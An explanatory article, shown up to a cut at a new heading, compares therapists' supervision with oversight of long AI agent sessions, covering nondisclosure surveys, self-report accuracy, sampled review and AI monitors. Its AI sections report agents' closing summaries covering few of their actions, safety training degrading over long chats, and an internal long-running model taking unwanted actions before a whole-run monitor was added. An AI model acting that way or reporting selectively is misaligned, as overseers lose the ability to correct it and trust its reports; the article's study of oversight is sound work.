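# Overseeing long AI sessions from a partial view: self-report, sampled recordings and live observation

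## Why overseers of long sessions see only part of them

The overseer of a session is the person or system responsible for judging, and where necessary correcting, the work done in it. A session is one continuous interaction, such as a therapy hour, a long chat or an AI agent's run on a task. Overseers seldom watch a whole session. They work from a partial view, which leaves out some of what happened, and anything relevant that doesn't reach them is an omission. Psychotherapists have long trained one another from partial views, and researchers have measured what their supervisors miss. AI systems now work or talk with people for hours at a stretch, so their users and developers face much the same problem, though they usually have a full record.

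A trainee therapist spends 50 minutes with a client and later that week describes the session to her supervisor from memory and a page of notes. The supervisor was not in the room and has no recording. Similarly, a coding agent, an AI system that works on software by issuing its own commands, may run for 200 turns (calls to the underlying model) on a user's project and then report which files it changed, which tests passed and that the bug is gone. The user reads this closing message, perhaps glances at the changed code, and moves on. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a message referred to about one action in eleven.

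An AI session leaves a transcript, the written record of its messages, commands and results, which the user can open. This gives the user one advantage over the supervisor, but few people read a transcript all the way through. In interviews that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

### Clinical supervision

In clinical supervision, an experienced clinician regularly reviews a less experienced one's cases. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, the protocol for a systematic review, describes the core of supervision as one-to-one tuition on specific patients, with safe and effective treatment as the ultimate goal. The supervisor is also responsible for those patients. The *Supervision Guidelines* (2020) of ASPPB, the association of psychology licensing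 boards in the United States and Canada, list both monitoring client care and mentoring the supervisee among the supervisor's duties, and name protecting the public as a paramount goal. A definition in the Psychotherapy Bulletin adds gatekeeping, which means the supervisor helps decide who goes on to practise independently. Trainees therefore have to disclose their mistakes to the person who assesses them, and in surveys most admit to withholding something.

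Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, call supervision "the first line for quality assurance in treatment". Supervisors most often rely on self-report, an account of the session by the person who did the work. Gray, Erickson and Kehkashan (2014), in *The Effects of Observation on Self-Efficacy and Satisfaction of Pre-Licensed Counselors*, cite six earlier studies in support. They asked newly licensed counsellors in one large southern US state how often a supervisor had listened to their tapes, watched their videos or sat in on their work. Of the 294 who answered, 38 percent said never, 37 percent said seldom, and only 8 percent said always or almost always. Four in five of the counsellors they wrote to did not reply, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

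Recordings of supervision meetings provide similar evidence. In *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT*, Dorsey, Kerns and colleagues (2018) coded 438 meetings from public mental health organisations in Washington State. Conditions were favourable because every supervisor had trained in the treatment under discussion. Supervisors and clinicians discussed each case for 12.4 minutes on average, and supervisors rarely used techniques that would have let them observe the clinician's skills, such as reviewing a tape of the therapy session.

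More recent figures concern fidelity, which is how closely a therapist delivers a treatment as its designers intended. Marriott, Meyer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 191 behavioural health workers in Indiana for *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care*. About two thirds said that their agency monitors which treatments its staff deliver. Of these, 59 percent named therapist self-report as a method, 59 percent chart review, 12 percent recordings and 3 percent live observation. Therapists largely write the charts themselves, so chart review is also mostly self-report.

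Lack of time is a big reason overseers see only part of long sessions. In a study by Dorsey and colleagues, supervisors had 7.5 clinicians each on average, and each clinician had about 30 clients. At those averages, one supervisor is indirectly responsible for about 225 clients. If each client came weekly for 50 minutes, watching every session would take nearly 190 hours a week.

The source of information may also affect an overseer's judgment. Gray and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Rogers and McDonald of instructors who supervised social work students on placement. Instructors who relied mainly on students' self-evaluations rated them ready for practice more often than instructors who relied mainly on direct observation. This doesn't show which ratings were right, but an overseer who relies on self-report should expect a more favorable account.

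### Scalable oversight

Research on scalable oversight addresses a broader version of this problem, which is how to supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the aim as letting weaker but trustworthy overseers, whether people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators, supervise and constrain stronger systems. In debate, two models argue against each other so that a weaker judge hears objections it would not have found alone. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling split a hard judgement into pieces that a person can manage and then recombine the answers. Other researchers train strong models under the supervision of weak ones to see how much of the strong model's ability survives. Overman and Bayati observe that most of these methods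 address single exchanges and not long sequences of actions.

Difficulty and volume are separate obstacles to oversight. A reader may be unable to judge even one page of an AI-written proof, however much time she has. In a long coding session, the user may be able to judge each step, such as whether a command deleted the right folder, but have too many steps to check. The comparison with therapy is closest when volume is the obstacle, because an experienced supervisor could judge any five minutes of the trainee's session if she saw them.

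### Three ways to learn what happened

An overseer who missed all or part of a session can rely on self-report, a sampled recording or live observation.

| Form of oversight | What reaches the overseer | When | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | An account by the one who did the work: a trainee's description, case notes, an agent's closing summary | Usually after the session | The worker |
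| Sampled recording | Chosen sessions, or chosen parts of them, from a tape or transcript | After the events on the record | The overseer, a fixed rule, chance, a monitor or the worker |
| Live observation | The session as it happens | During the session, with or without the power to step in | The overseer, by choosing when to watch and what to attend to |

The last column needs the most care. A trainee who brings her best tape to supervision has supplied a real recording, but her choice of tape can hide as much as a selective description would. A fixed rule takes that choice away. *An Empirical Method for Spot-Checking Supervision Videotapes*, for instance, recommends that supervisors watch minutes 0–5, 15–20, 30–35 and 40–45 of a counselling video, 20 minutes in all.

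In AI sessions, the passages people review are often selected by a monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags problems. If a monitor reads a finished transcript and passes three suspicious passages to an engineer, the engineer is reviewing a sampled recording, even though the monitor read the whole transcript, with some errors. If the monitor reads while the agent works and can pause the agent, this is live observation.

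Each of these arrangements has a miss rate, the share of real problems that it fails to catch. Measuring it requires a fuller record than the overseer had. Researchers can check a therapist's account against a tape, for example, but a supervisor who has only the account cannot tell how much it leaves out.

### How long AI sessions are

Most coding sessions are short. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and had 3 user messages, 15 calls to the model and 13 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). At the 90th percentile, a session lasted just under three hours and had 15 user messages, about 100 model calls and 111 tool calls. More than a million sessions in the sample went past 100 model calls.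 Users started few of the calls, since 87 percent followed from the agent's own previous step.

Volunteers who publish their logs run longer sessions than the Copilot average. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. That is about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session, compared with Copilot means of 6 and 44. These developers are early adopters, so they probably rely on their agents more than most developers do. In the data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (everything the agent does in response to one prompt) takes about 20 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more.

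Overseeing a long session can require a lot of inspection. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who gives feedback as the work proceeds. In one of its longest sessions, the agent took over 1,000 steps. The simulated user sent 27 messages and made 332 tool calls to inspect the agent's work so that it could write them.

The number of actions in a session understates how much an overseer would have to read. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records at the University of Washington, includes the amount of accumulated text the model takes in at each step. The median is 126,000 tokens for Claude and 116,000 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process, and they average roughly three quarters of an English word. The medians are therefore on the order of 90,000 words, the length of a novel, compared with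 perhaps 7,000 words in a 50-minute conversation, although much of the text is code and command output. The 99th percentile for Claude is 918,000 tokens. These percentiles are calculated across steps, not sessions, so long sessions weigh more heavily in them.

### What length does to oversight

Longer sessions take more time to read, and their evidence is also harder to piece together. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that the evidence for a single decision is often scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. One of their examples is an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which can change the population that the analysis describes. The reason might appear in a passing remark, the deletion in a much later command, and the effect only in the size of an output file. All three can look routine, and a user has to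 connect them to notice that the agent made a choice the user might have wanted to make. Delegation spreads the evidence further. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent handed at least one task to a second agent.

When a session's accumulated text becomes too long for the model, the software condenses it, a step that developers call compaction. Liu and colleagues found compaction in only 7.8 percent of Copilot sessions, but it affected 44 percent of all tokens and removed more than 70 percent of the text the model had been working from. An agent that writes its closing summary after compaction may itself have only a partial view of the session.

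An AI's behaviour can also change during a session. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. An overseer who checked only the first part of that conversation would see the correct response and miss the later failure.

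OpenAI has reported progress since then. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company says an updated GPT-5 is over 95 percent reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further training to connect warning signs that are far apart. On tests that imitate high-risk conversations, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. A percentage gain does not show how many conversations still go wrong, and OpenAI still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

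The same update uses a partial view to address risks that build up over separate conversations. A model writes short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier exchanges, and ChatGPT draws on them later if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they were good but contained some errors.

Agents that work alone for long periods have shown a related weakness. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model that could work for hours, days or even weeks. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training this ability helped the model follow its instructions for longer.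 Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire run, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. An overseer who checks only a sample of separate steps could miss such a problem.

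## What supervisees leave out, and why

A supervisor who relies on self-report can miss an event for three reasons. The trainee may know that it matters and withhold it, which is nondisclosure in the strict sense. She may notice it but think it too minor to mention. Or she may not notice it at all. Researchers have surveyed supervisees about nondisclosure since the 1990s. They have learned a good deal about what supervisees withhold, less about what they dismiss as minor, and almost nothing about what they fail to notice.

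### A missed sign of suicide risk

Suppose a client tells a trainee therapist near the end of a session that he has given his dog to his sister. Giving away something treasured can be a warning sign of suicide, and a careful therapist would ask about it. The trainee doesn't, and at supervision that week she describes the client as low but engaged. She might give her supervisor that same account for any of three reasons. Perhaps she realised on the way home that she should have asked, and kept quiet because her supervisor will soon be assessing her. Perhaps she assumed the client was moving to a smaller flat, and spent her time with the supervisor on his marriage instead. Or perhaps she was working out her next question and didn't take the remark in.

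The remedy depends on which of these happened. A trainee who is hiding the lapse might admit it to a supervisor she trusted more. If she thought the remark was about housing, a specific question, such as whether the client had given anything away lately, would probably get her to mention it. If she never took the remark in, no question can recover it, though being asked might prompt her to ask the client next time.

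Some real cases are harder to classify. Cook, Welfare and Romero asked American counselling trainees to describe something significant they had decided not to tell their placement supervisor. One had failed to ask a chronically suicidal client about suicidal thoughts during a session, and felt that the eventual assessment went badly. Another, at a school, knew that a pupil had begun to self-injure again. She said nothing because her supervisor would have had to inform the principal, who would tell the parents. She judged the injuries not to be life-threatening and wanted to keep the pupil's trust. She withheld this deliberately, but her decision depended on an estimate of risk that a supervisor should have checked.

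Hess, Knox and colleagues (2008), in *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision*, instead separate a conscious decision to distort or leave out significant information from unintentional withholding, in which a trainee tries and fails to convey how complex a session was, or is unsure what belongs in supervision. A trainee might mention the dog, for instance, but not the flat voice in which the client spoke of it. This distinction is useful because it includes details the trainee noticed and wanted to share but didn't get across, though it still leaves out whatever she didn't notice.

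### How many supervisees withhold something

The most familiar figure comes from Ladany, Hill, Corbett and Nutt, who in 1996 asked trainees in clinical and counselling psychology what they had withheld from their supervisors and why. They found that 97.2 percent had withheld something, with an average of about eight items each. Later papers disagree about what the percentage measures. Cook, Welfare and Romero give it as the share of trainees who withheld any information. Apostol, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*, give it as the share who withheld negative feelings about their supervisors, but Žvelc and Žvelc (2021), in *Supervisees' experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, put that share at 90 percent. Apostol and colleagues have probably mislabelled the figure, since both percentages can be right only if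 97.2 percent refers to any information.

Other researchers have varied the period they asked about and the question. Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked trainees only about their most recent supervision session, and gave them six categories of nondisclosure with examples. Reichelt and colleagues (2009) studied clinical psychology students who were supervised in groups. *Intentional Nondisclosure in Clinical Supervision by Prelicensed Counselors* (Cook, 2020) surveyed people who had finished their degrees but still had to work under supervision to earn a full licence. They rated 30 topics on a seven-point scale from full disclosure to a decision not to disclose. Žvelc and Žvelc gave supervisees in Slovenia a questionnaire after each of two consecutive sessions and asked whether they had preferred to keep anything to themselves, without suggesting categories.

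| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Share reporting something withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladany and colleagues | Psychology trainees | Their supervision so far | 97.2% of trainees |
| Cook | 107 prelicensed counsellors | 30 listed topics | 95.3% of counsellors |
| Mehr and colleagues | 204 trainees | One session, with six categories | 84.3% of trainees |
| Reichelt and colleagues | 55 psychology students | Group supervision | 74% of students |
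| Cook and colleagues | 110 counselling trainees | One significant thing not shared | 60% of trainees |
| Žvelc and Žvelc | 50 supervisees | The session just finished, open question | 21% of 90 sessions |

Much of the spread comes from how researchers asked and counted. The 95.3 percent in Cook's survey includes everyone who had been less than fully open about at least one of the 30 topics, and a rating of 2 out of 7 was enough to count. A smaller share, 53.3 percent, had kept at least one topic entirely to themselves. Only about one in ten recipients returned a usable questionnaire, and Cook acknowledges that people for whom nondisclosure was a current issue may have been more likely to reply.

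Žvelc and Žvelc attribute part of the gap between their 21 percent and the 84 percent of Mehr and colleagues to the list of categories. A list reminds people of incidents, and it may also make them feel less guilty by showing that the researchers expected such answers. The samples differed too. The Slovenian supervisees were 41 on average, more than half were past the beginner stage, and the older ones reported less nondisclosure.

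The averages per person vary in a similar way. According to Apostol and colleagues, the eight items in the 1996 study accumulated over an average of 15 supervision sessions, or roughly one item every two sessions. The trainees in the 2010 study reported a mean of 2.68 items from a single session, about five times the rate. People looking back over months of supervision probably forget most of the smaller things they left out. If prompts work the same way in supervision itself, a supervisor who asks "Anything else?" will hear less than one who goes through a list of specific topics.

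### What they withhold

Much of what supervisees leave out concerns the supervisor. In the 1996 study, they most often withheld negative reactions to the supervisor, followed by personal issues, clinical mistakes and worries about evaluation. Mehr and colleagues found that supervisees most commonly withheld a negative experience of supervision. When Cook ranked the 30 topics by how many counsellors had withheld them completely, the top 13 were all about supervision. More than a fifth of the counsellors had said nothing about a negative reaction to their supervisor's behaviour or attitudes, and 17 percent had not disclosed doubts about the supervisor's competence.

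These secrets matter less to an overseer than what happened in the therapy session. A trainee who finds her supervisor tiresome may still report her sessions accurately, so the headline percentages overstate how often supervisors miss something about a client. Clinical mistakes are more relevant, and Apostol and colleagues report that about 44 percent of the trainees in the 1996 study had withheld one. Their examples include forgetting to follow up a referral and doing an incomplete risk assessment.

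Cook's survey found more openness about mistakes. Of the 103 counsellors who had made one, 71 told their supervisor in full, 31 told part of it and only one said nothing. They were less open about interactions with clients that had gone badly. Of the 66 who had had one, 17 gave a full account and 48 a partial one. A partial account at least gives the supervisor something to ask about, though the survey doesn't show how much the counsellors left out.

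Walsh and colleagues (2002), whose study Žvelc and Žvelc describe, asked participants to think of a clinical mistake they had made and write down whom they had told. Ninety percent had told the supervisor in their training programme. That figure is probably too high, because people asked to pick one mistake may pick one they have already discussed. Even so, together with Cook's numbers, it suggests that supervisees tell a supervisor, in some form, about most of the mistakes they recognise.

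Trainees sometimes leave out important things that they don't regard as mistakes. Of the 66 trainees who gave Cook and colleagues an example of something they had withheld, 18 described a negative reaction to the supervisor, 15 a clinical mistake and 16 a general observation about a client. These observations included a student drinking alcohol on campus and a student saying she was pregnant. Another trainee let clients miss more appointments than her supervisor allowed, and sometimes didn't mention it when they did. A supervisor might well have seen a problem in any of these, but had no chance to judge.

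Personal matters are harder to assess. Ladany and colleagues regarded some silence about them as healthy, since trainees can't discuss everything. But a trainee's private life can affect her work. One trainee told Cook and colleagues that she hadn't told her supervisor a client reminded her of her late mother, because she didn't want to talk about her grief. Therapists call such a reaction countertransference, meaning feelings towards a client that come partly from the therapist's own history, and supervisors usually want to know about it.

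### Why they keep quiet

Trainees have a reason to protect their image because their supervisors also assess them. In the answers that Cook and colleagues coded, the most common reason for leaving things out was wanting to make a good impression (13 of 66). Mehr and colleagues also found this among the top reasons, along with deference to the supervisor and fear of negative consequences. AI developers face a related incentive problem when they decide whether to reward a model for admitting its mistakes.

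Some trainees withheld information for reasons other than fear of a bad assessment. Some expected their supervisor to act on it in a way they thought wrong. The trainee who knew about the drinking believed that her supervisor would go to those in charge of discipline without first talking to the student. She kept the information from her supervisor because the supervisor had the power to intervene. Eight trainees gave embarrassment or another painful feeling as their reason, and another eight considered the supervisor incompetent or could not reach them.

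Eight more thought the matter unimportant, which was also among the most common reasons in the 1996 study. These answers are the surveys' main evidence about discounted events, and they cover very different cases. One trainee had fallen behind on her case notes and soon caught up. Another trainee's client told her that he liked how she looked and that her voice excited him. She told herself that she did not understand how he meant it and that he would stop if she ignored him. Both trainees may have been sincere about their reasons, but almost any supervisor would have wanted to hear about the second client.

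Supervisees also shape what they do report. In a 1996 survey by Yourman and Farber, 47 percent said they told their supervisor what he or she wanted to hear with moderate to high frequency. An account can mislead even if it covers every topic. The trainee in the earlier example could mention the dog but imply that she had explored the subject more fully than she had.

Supervisors get few signs that trainees are withholding something. Mehr and colleagues found that 83 percent of trainees who withheld something did so passively, meaning that neither they nor the supervisor raised the topic. Changing the subject or openly declining to discuss it, the alternatives, might have alerted the supervisor. *Psychotherapy trainees' experience of counterproductive events in supervision* (2001) describes events in supervision that trainees found harmful. Most of the trainees did not tell their supervisors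 about the experience, and most believed their supervisors had not realised it was counterproductive.

Other people often knew what trainees had withheld from the supervisor responsible for the case. Of the trainees in the 1996 study who withheld something, 53 percent had told a peer in the field. Ladany and colleagues also found that 15 percent of trainees had consulted another supervisor.

### What makes supervisees more open

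Apostol and colleagues studied what affects how much supervisees disclose, using a meta-ethnography, which combines the interpretations of several qualitative studies into one account. It covered eight studies with 180 supervisees. Supervisees spoke more freely with supervisors they trusted, who were curious and collaborative and made clear what supervision was for, and told rigid or authoritarian supervisors less. They also weighed the risk to their reputation against the likely benefit of speaking up, and some became more guarded after an earlier disclosure had gone badly. Disclosure also depended on the nature of the client's problem and the supervisee's stage of training.

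Apostol and colleagues could describe these conditions but not rank them or estimate how much changing any one would increase disclosure, because almost every factor appeared in almost every study and the participants were unevenly spread across the studies. Of the 180 supervisees in the synthesis, 110 came from the single study by Cook, Welfare and Romero, who collected written answers to two questions, while the smallest study had three participants.

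Two of their examples bear on the design of oversight. A British clinical psychologist objected to having the same person as manager and clinical supervisor, because they did not want to tell a manager much about what they were doing badly. In an American study, a trainee held back in supervision meetings because she knew a course instructor watched the videos, and she feared that what she said would get back to another instructor. A recording that gives one overseer a better view may therefore lead a worker to tell another overseer less.

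Some quantitative evidence suggests that the supervisory relationship matters. Mehr and colleagues found that trainees withheld less when they reported a better supervisory working alliance, which roughly means agreement on goals and tasks and a bond of trust. More anxious trainees withheld more, but Žvelc and Žvelc report that a later study did not confirm that anxiety reduces willingness to disclose. These are correlations, and the influence may run both ways. Mistrust can lead a trainee to hide things, and a supervisor who hears only part of the story may give poor advice that further reduces the trainee's trust.

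Hess and colleagues interviewed 14 psychology interns near the end of their final training year, each about one significant thing they hadn't told their supervisor. Eight described good relationships with their supervisors and six described problematic ones. Typically, interns in problematic relationships hid their dissatisfaction with supervision, while those in good relationships hid clinical matters, such as their feelings about a client or a mistake they thought they had made. The interviews show that even a trusted supervisor can miss something about a client, but they can't show how often nondisclosure happens, because the researchers recruited people to talk about it.

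One intern, whom Hess and colleagues call Pat, described his supervisor as among the best he had ever had. But he hid how much he liked one of his clients and how reluctant he was to let the client go, because he feared his supervisor would think he had boundary problems. He said it would have been easier to disclose this if the supervisor had asked. Other interns in good supervisory relationships typically agreed, or said it would have helped if the supervisor had described a similar experience. Interns in problematic relationships typically said that nothing would have helped, or that they didn't know what would. One of them, Alex, became cautious about which clients she presented, so her supervisor didn't hear about some cases at all.

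Asking directly can fail when trust is low. In the study by Cook and colleagues, one trainee's supervisor asked whether anything was hindering their relationship. The trainee lied and said everything was fine. She said she did so because of the difference in power, the video camera and worries about confidentiality. A supervisor who believed her would have been worse informed than one who had not asked.

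Experienced supervisees leave things out too. Žvelc and Žvelc found no significant correlation between nondisclosure and professional level, and Yourman and Farber found no connection with years of training. Cook's counsellors had all completed their degrees.

It is less clear how much clients suffer. Interns in both of Hess and colleagues' groups typically believed their silence had harmed their clinical work, for example by making them more anxious and less attentive to clients. Žvelc and Žvelc asked ten supervisees about the therapy session that followed supervision. All five who had withheld nothing said supervision had influenced the session positively. Of the five who had withheld something, one reported a positive influence and one a mixed one, and three cases were inconclusive. Nobody asked the clients, and ten supervisees are too few to settle the question.

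### What the surveys cannot count

All of these figures are self-reported. A trainee who hides a mistake from her supervisor may also hide it from a researcher, even on an anonymous form, or she may have forgotten it. Prompts and anonymity can reduce these problems, but they don't help her report events she never noticed.

In the example of the dog, a trainee who missed the client's remark could truthfully answer that she had withheld nothing. Depending on the question, so could one who heard it and thought it trivial. Cook, Welfare and Romero asked for something that trainees had thought significant, so the 40 percent who reported no such incident may include some who missed or misjudged a serious one. A perceptive trainee might even report more nondisclosure than a less perceptive one, because she recognises more of her mistakes and so has more to hide.

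The share of supervisees who admit to nondisclosure does not measure how often supervisors miss problems, because it includes complaints about supervisors that have no bearing on any client and excludes everything the supervisee failed to see. Some researchers have looked for what therapists fail to see by comparing therapists' ratings of their own sessions with recordings.

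## How therapists' reports compare with recordings of the same sessions

Researchers compare a therapist's account with a recording by asking her which techniques she used in the session and how thoroughly, then having trained observers answer the same questions from the recording. The comparison reveals honest mistakes as well as deliberate misreporting.

The questions usually concern fidelity. A typical list includes teaching a client how activity affects mood, or helping parents set rules, but has no entry for a warning sign the therapist overlooked. These studies therefore measure how well therapists describe their own technique, and offer only indirect evidence about how often therapists fail to notice something about a client.

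### Reliability and accuracy

A therapist's reports are reliable if they rank sessions in the same order as observers do, and accurate if they give the right level. An invented example shows how much reliability and accuracy can differ. Suppose a therapist and a team of observers each count how many of twelve listed techniques she used in each of five sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Average |
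|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers' count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Therapist's count | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The therapist's counts put the sessions in the right order, and the correlation between the two rows is 1.0. However, each count is four too high. Her supervisor could use the reports to find the session in which she used the fewest techniques, but if he took them at face value, he would think she had used five in that session when she had used one.

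A supervisor can easily correct a constant error like this by subtracting four. He would need some recordings to find the right number, and the correction works only if the error stays about the same across therapists and sessions.

Therapists' real reports are usually less reliable than the invented ones. *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment* (Hogue, Bobek and colleagues, 2019) describes most earlier comparisons as disappointing, with weak to modest agreement between therapists and observers. A few studies found moderate reliability, but the therapists in them still reported using the treatment much more than observers thought they had. Therapists trained for research trials showed the same bias as those in ordinary clinics.

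### The Philadelphia trial

*A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence* (Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Philadelphia that tested whether a better way of asking therapists about their sessions would make their reports more accurate. The researchers recruited 126 clinicians from 27 community mental health agencies. The clinicians treated young people with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Each clinician recorded sessions with up to three clients, and observers scored the recordings for 12 CBT techniques. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three ways of describing the same sessions.

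Beidas, Maclean and colleagues (2016), in *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods*, described three ways for clinicians to report which techniques they had used in a session. Clinicians in the self-report group filled in a questionnaire within 48 hours, rating their use of each technique from 1 to 7. They had definitions of the techniques and half an hour of training with worked examples, which is more help than most therapists get. A second group did chart-stimulated recall, a method from medicine. Each clinician described the session to an interviewer while consulting the client's file, and the interviewer then asked about techniques the clinician hadn't mentioned. Clinicians in the third group identified the techniques they had used and demonstrated each one in a role-play with a researcher, who scored it. The plan allowed up to a week for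 the interviews and role-plays.

On average, the role-play scores did not differ significantly from those for the recordings in the number of techniques, their average rating or the rating of the most prominent one. Self-report and chart-stimulated recall both overestimated what clinicians had done, self-report by a larger margin.

Beidas and colleagues had expected self-report to do worst because therapists might not understand the technical terms, might want to look good, and, with about 30 sessions a week, might forget individual sessions. Forgetting is probably not the main explanation. Clinicians who had the file to remind them still overestimated, while those in the role-play group, who could have waited longer than the self-report group, came closest to the recordings. Confusion over terms was a reason to expect under-reporting, and the training was meant to prevent that confusion.

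The results fit better with a difference between describing what was done and acting it out. A clinician who asked one question about a client's gloomy prediction might sincerely report that she had challenged his negative thinking. If she acts out the exchange, the researcher hears one question and scores that. Clinicians may also inflate their reports to look good, though they could embellish a role-play too.

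A role-play is an imperfect substitute for a recording because the clinician still chooses what to act out. A remark she didn't take in, such as the client's comment about giving away his dog, would not appear. The role-play scores also matched the recordings only on average, so they may not match for a particular session.

### Experience and the size of the error

Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, looked more closely at the self-report group, analysing 100 sessions from 36 clinicians, each session with a different client. Clinicians reported a median of 7 techniques per session, while observers heard a median of 3. Clinicians also overstated how thoroughly they had worked. Their median rating for the most prominent technique in a session was 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5 from observers.

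The error also varied with experience. Each additional year in practice was associated with 0.12 more techniques reported per session and 0.05 fewer observed. At that rate, if one clinician had ten more years of experience than another, the gap between her reports and the observers' counts would be about 1.7 techniques larger.

Experienced clinicians reported using more CBT than newer ones did, but observers heard less of it from them, so a supervisor can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed number. A manager who used the reports to decide who needed more training would pick the newer clinicians. Schriger and colleagues suggest that self-report may reflect what clinicians believe they do, or what they think they ought to report. Philadelphia's public mental health system had promoted CBT for years, and its longer-serving clinicians may have felt more obliged to say they used it.

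The finding about experience is less certain than the finding of overall inflation. It comes from 36 clinicians in one city, and the researchers tested four possible predictors against three scores without adjusting for the number of tests. Using less CBT also doesn't necessarily make therapy worse, since experienced clinicians may draw on approaches the list didn't cover. Even then, the gap between their reports and the recordings would still be a problem for their supervisors.

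### Family therapists who reported more reliably

Therapists' reports matched observers' ratings more closely in the study by Marino and colleagues. Eighteen therapists at a New York clinic recorded 165 sessions with adolescents or their families between 2007 and 2012. Right after each session they rated their use of seven family therapy techniques, and two observers later rated the recording. Overall agreement between therapists and observers was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers class as excellent.

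They used a form of intraclass correlation, which drops when two raters differ in level or ranking. The invented reports in the table would score below zero despite their perfect ranking. A score of 0.76 therefore means that these therapists ranked their sessions much as observers did and were not badly wrong about the level.

Agreement varied widely by technique, which the overall score does not show. It was 0.72 for work on parental monitoring and family rules, but only 0.31 for core relational themes, the issues such as trust or fairness that underlie everyday family arguments. Therapists overstated their work on these themes and how much they had explained about normal adolescent development. They understated their work on family communication and attachment. Adding up the seven ratings partly cancels these opposite errors. A supervisor could rely more on a therapist's report that she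 had done a lot of family work that day than on her report that she and the family had explored trust.

Therapists were less accurate when they saw one person alone. In these individual sessions they overestimated their overall use of family techniques, rating it 2.05 on average, against the observers' 1.77. When several family members attended, the averages were 2.45 and 2.27, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two gaps, 0.28 and 0.18, are not very different, so the overall ratings alone are weak evidence that the type of session matters. The ratings of separate techniques are better evidence, since therapists matched the observers on four of seven techniques in family sessions but only one of six in individual sessions.

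Several things could explain why these therapists did better than the clinicians in Philadelphia. They had three hours of training on the rating form and completed it immediately. They all worked at one clinic that taught and supervised a single approach, whereas the Philadelphia clinicians had trained in various forms of CBT, and some had not joined the city's training programmes. The New York therapists also chose which sessions to submit, while the plan in Philadelphia was to pick clients at random. If the New York therapists sent in sessions that had gone well, the results may overstate how accurate their reports usually are.

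### Why some techniques are easier to report

Agreeing a curfew with a parent is a distinct event that a therapist can remember and an observer can hear. It is much harder to say whether the conversation about the curfew also explored trust. The therapist may count it because she had trust in mind throughout, while observers can judge only by what she said. Marino and colleagues think therapists partly rated their intentions, although the instructions were to rate only what they had done.

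Intentions may be especially hard to separate from actions in individual sessions, where the relationships being discussed can't be observed. For one of the seven techniques, preparing someone for a future family session, therapists and observers barely agreed in individual sessions (0.10) but agreed fairly well when other family members were present (0.66). Being able to see the relationships can't be the whole explanation, however, because agreement about communication and attachment was slightly lower in family sessions than in individual ones.

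Therapists may leave out of their reports what they do by habit. Communication and attachment was the technique observers heard most often, and therapists underrated their use of it in both kinds of session. Marino and colleagues suggest that therapists saw it as the background to all their work and so did not count it as something they did. A report can therefore understate routine work and overstate what the worker was consciously trying to do.

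Some of the disagreement may be the observers' fault. A therapist who asks a teenager how his father would react to bad news may be working on the boy's relationship with his father in a way that an outsider doesn't recognise. The observers in New York agreed closely with each other about the total (0.88), but their agreement on individual techniques was as low as 0.63. We can't expect therapists to agree with observers more closely than the observers agree with each other.

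Therapists can also learn to judge themselves more as observers do. Hogue and colleagues planned a year of weekly online practice in which clinicians watch a five- to eight-minute video clip, rate the techniques in it and immediately see the correct ratings. According to Schriger and colleagues, this kind of online training has since made self-reports in family therapy more reliable and more accurate. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a pilot trial, and the training covers only techniques on the list.

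### Supervision from video or from a verbal report

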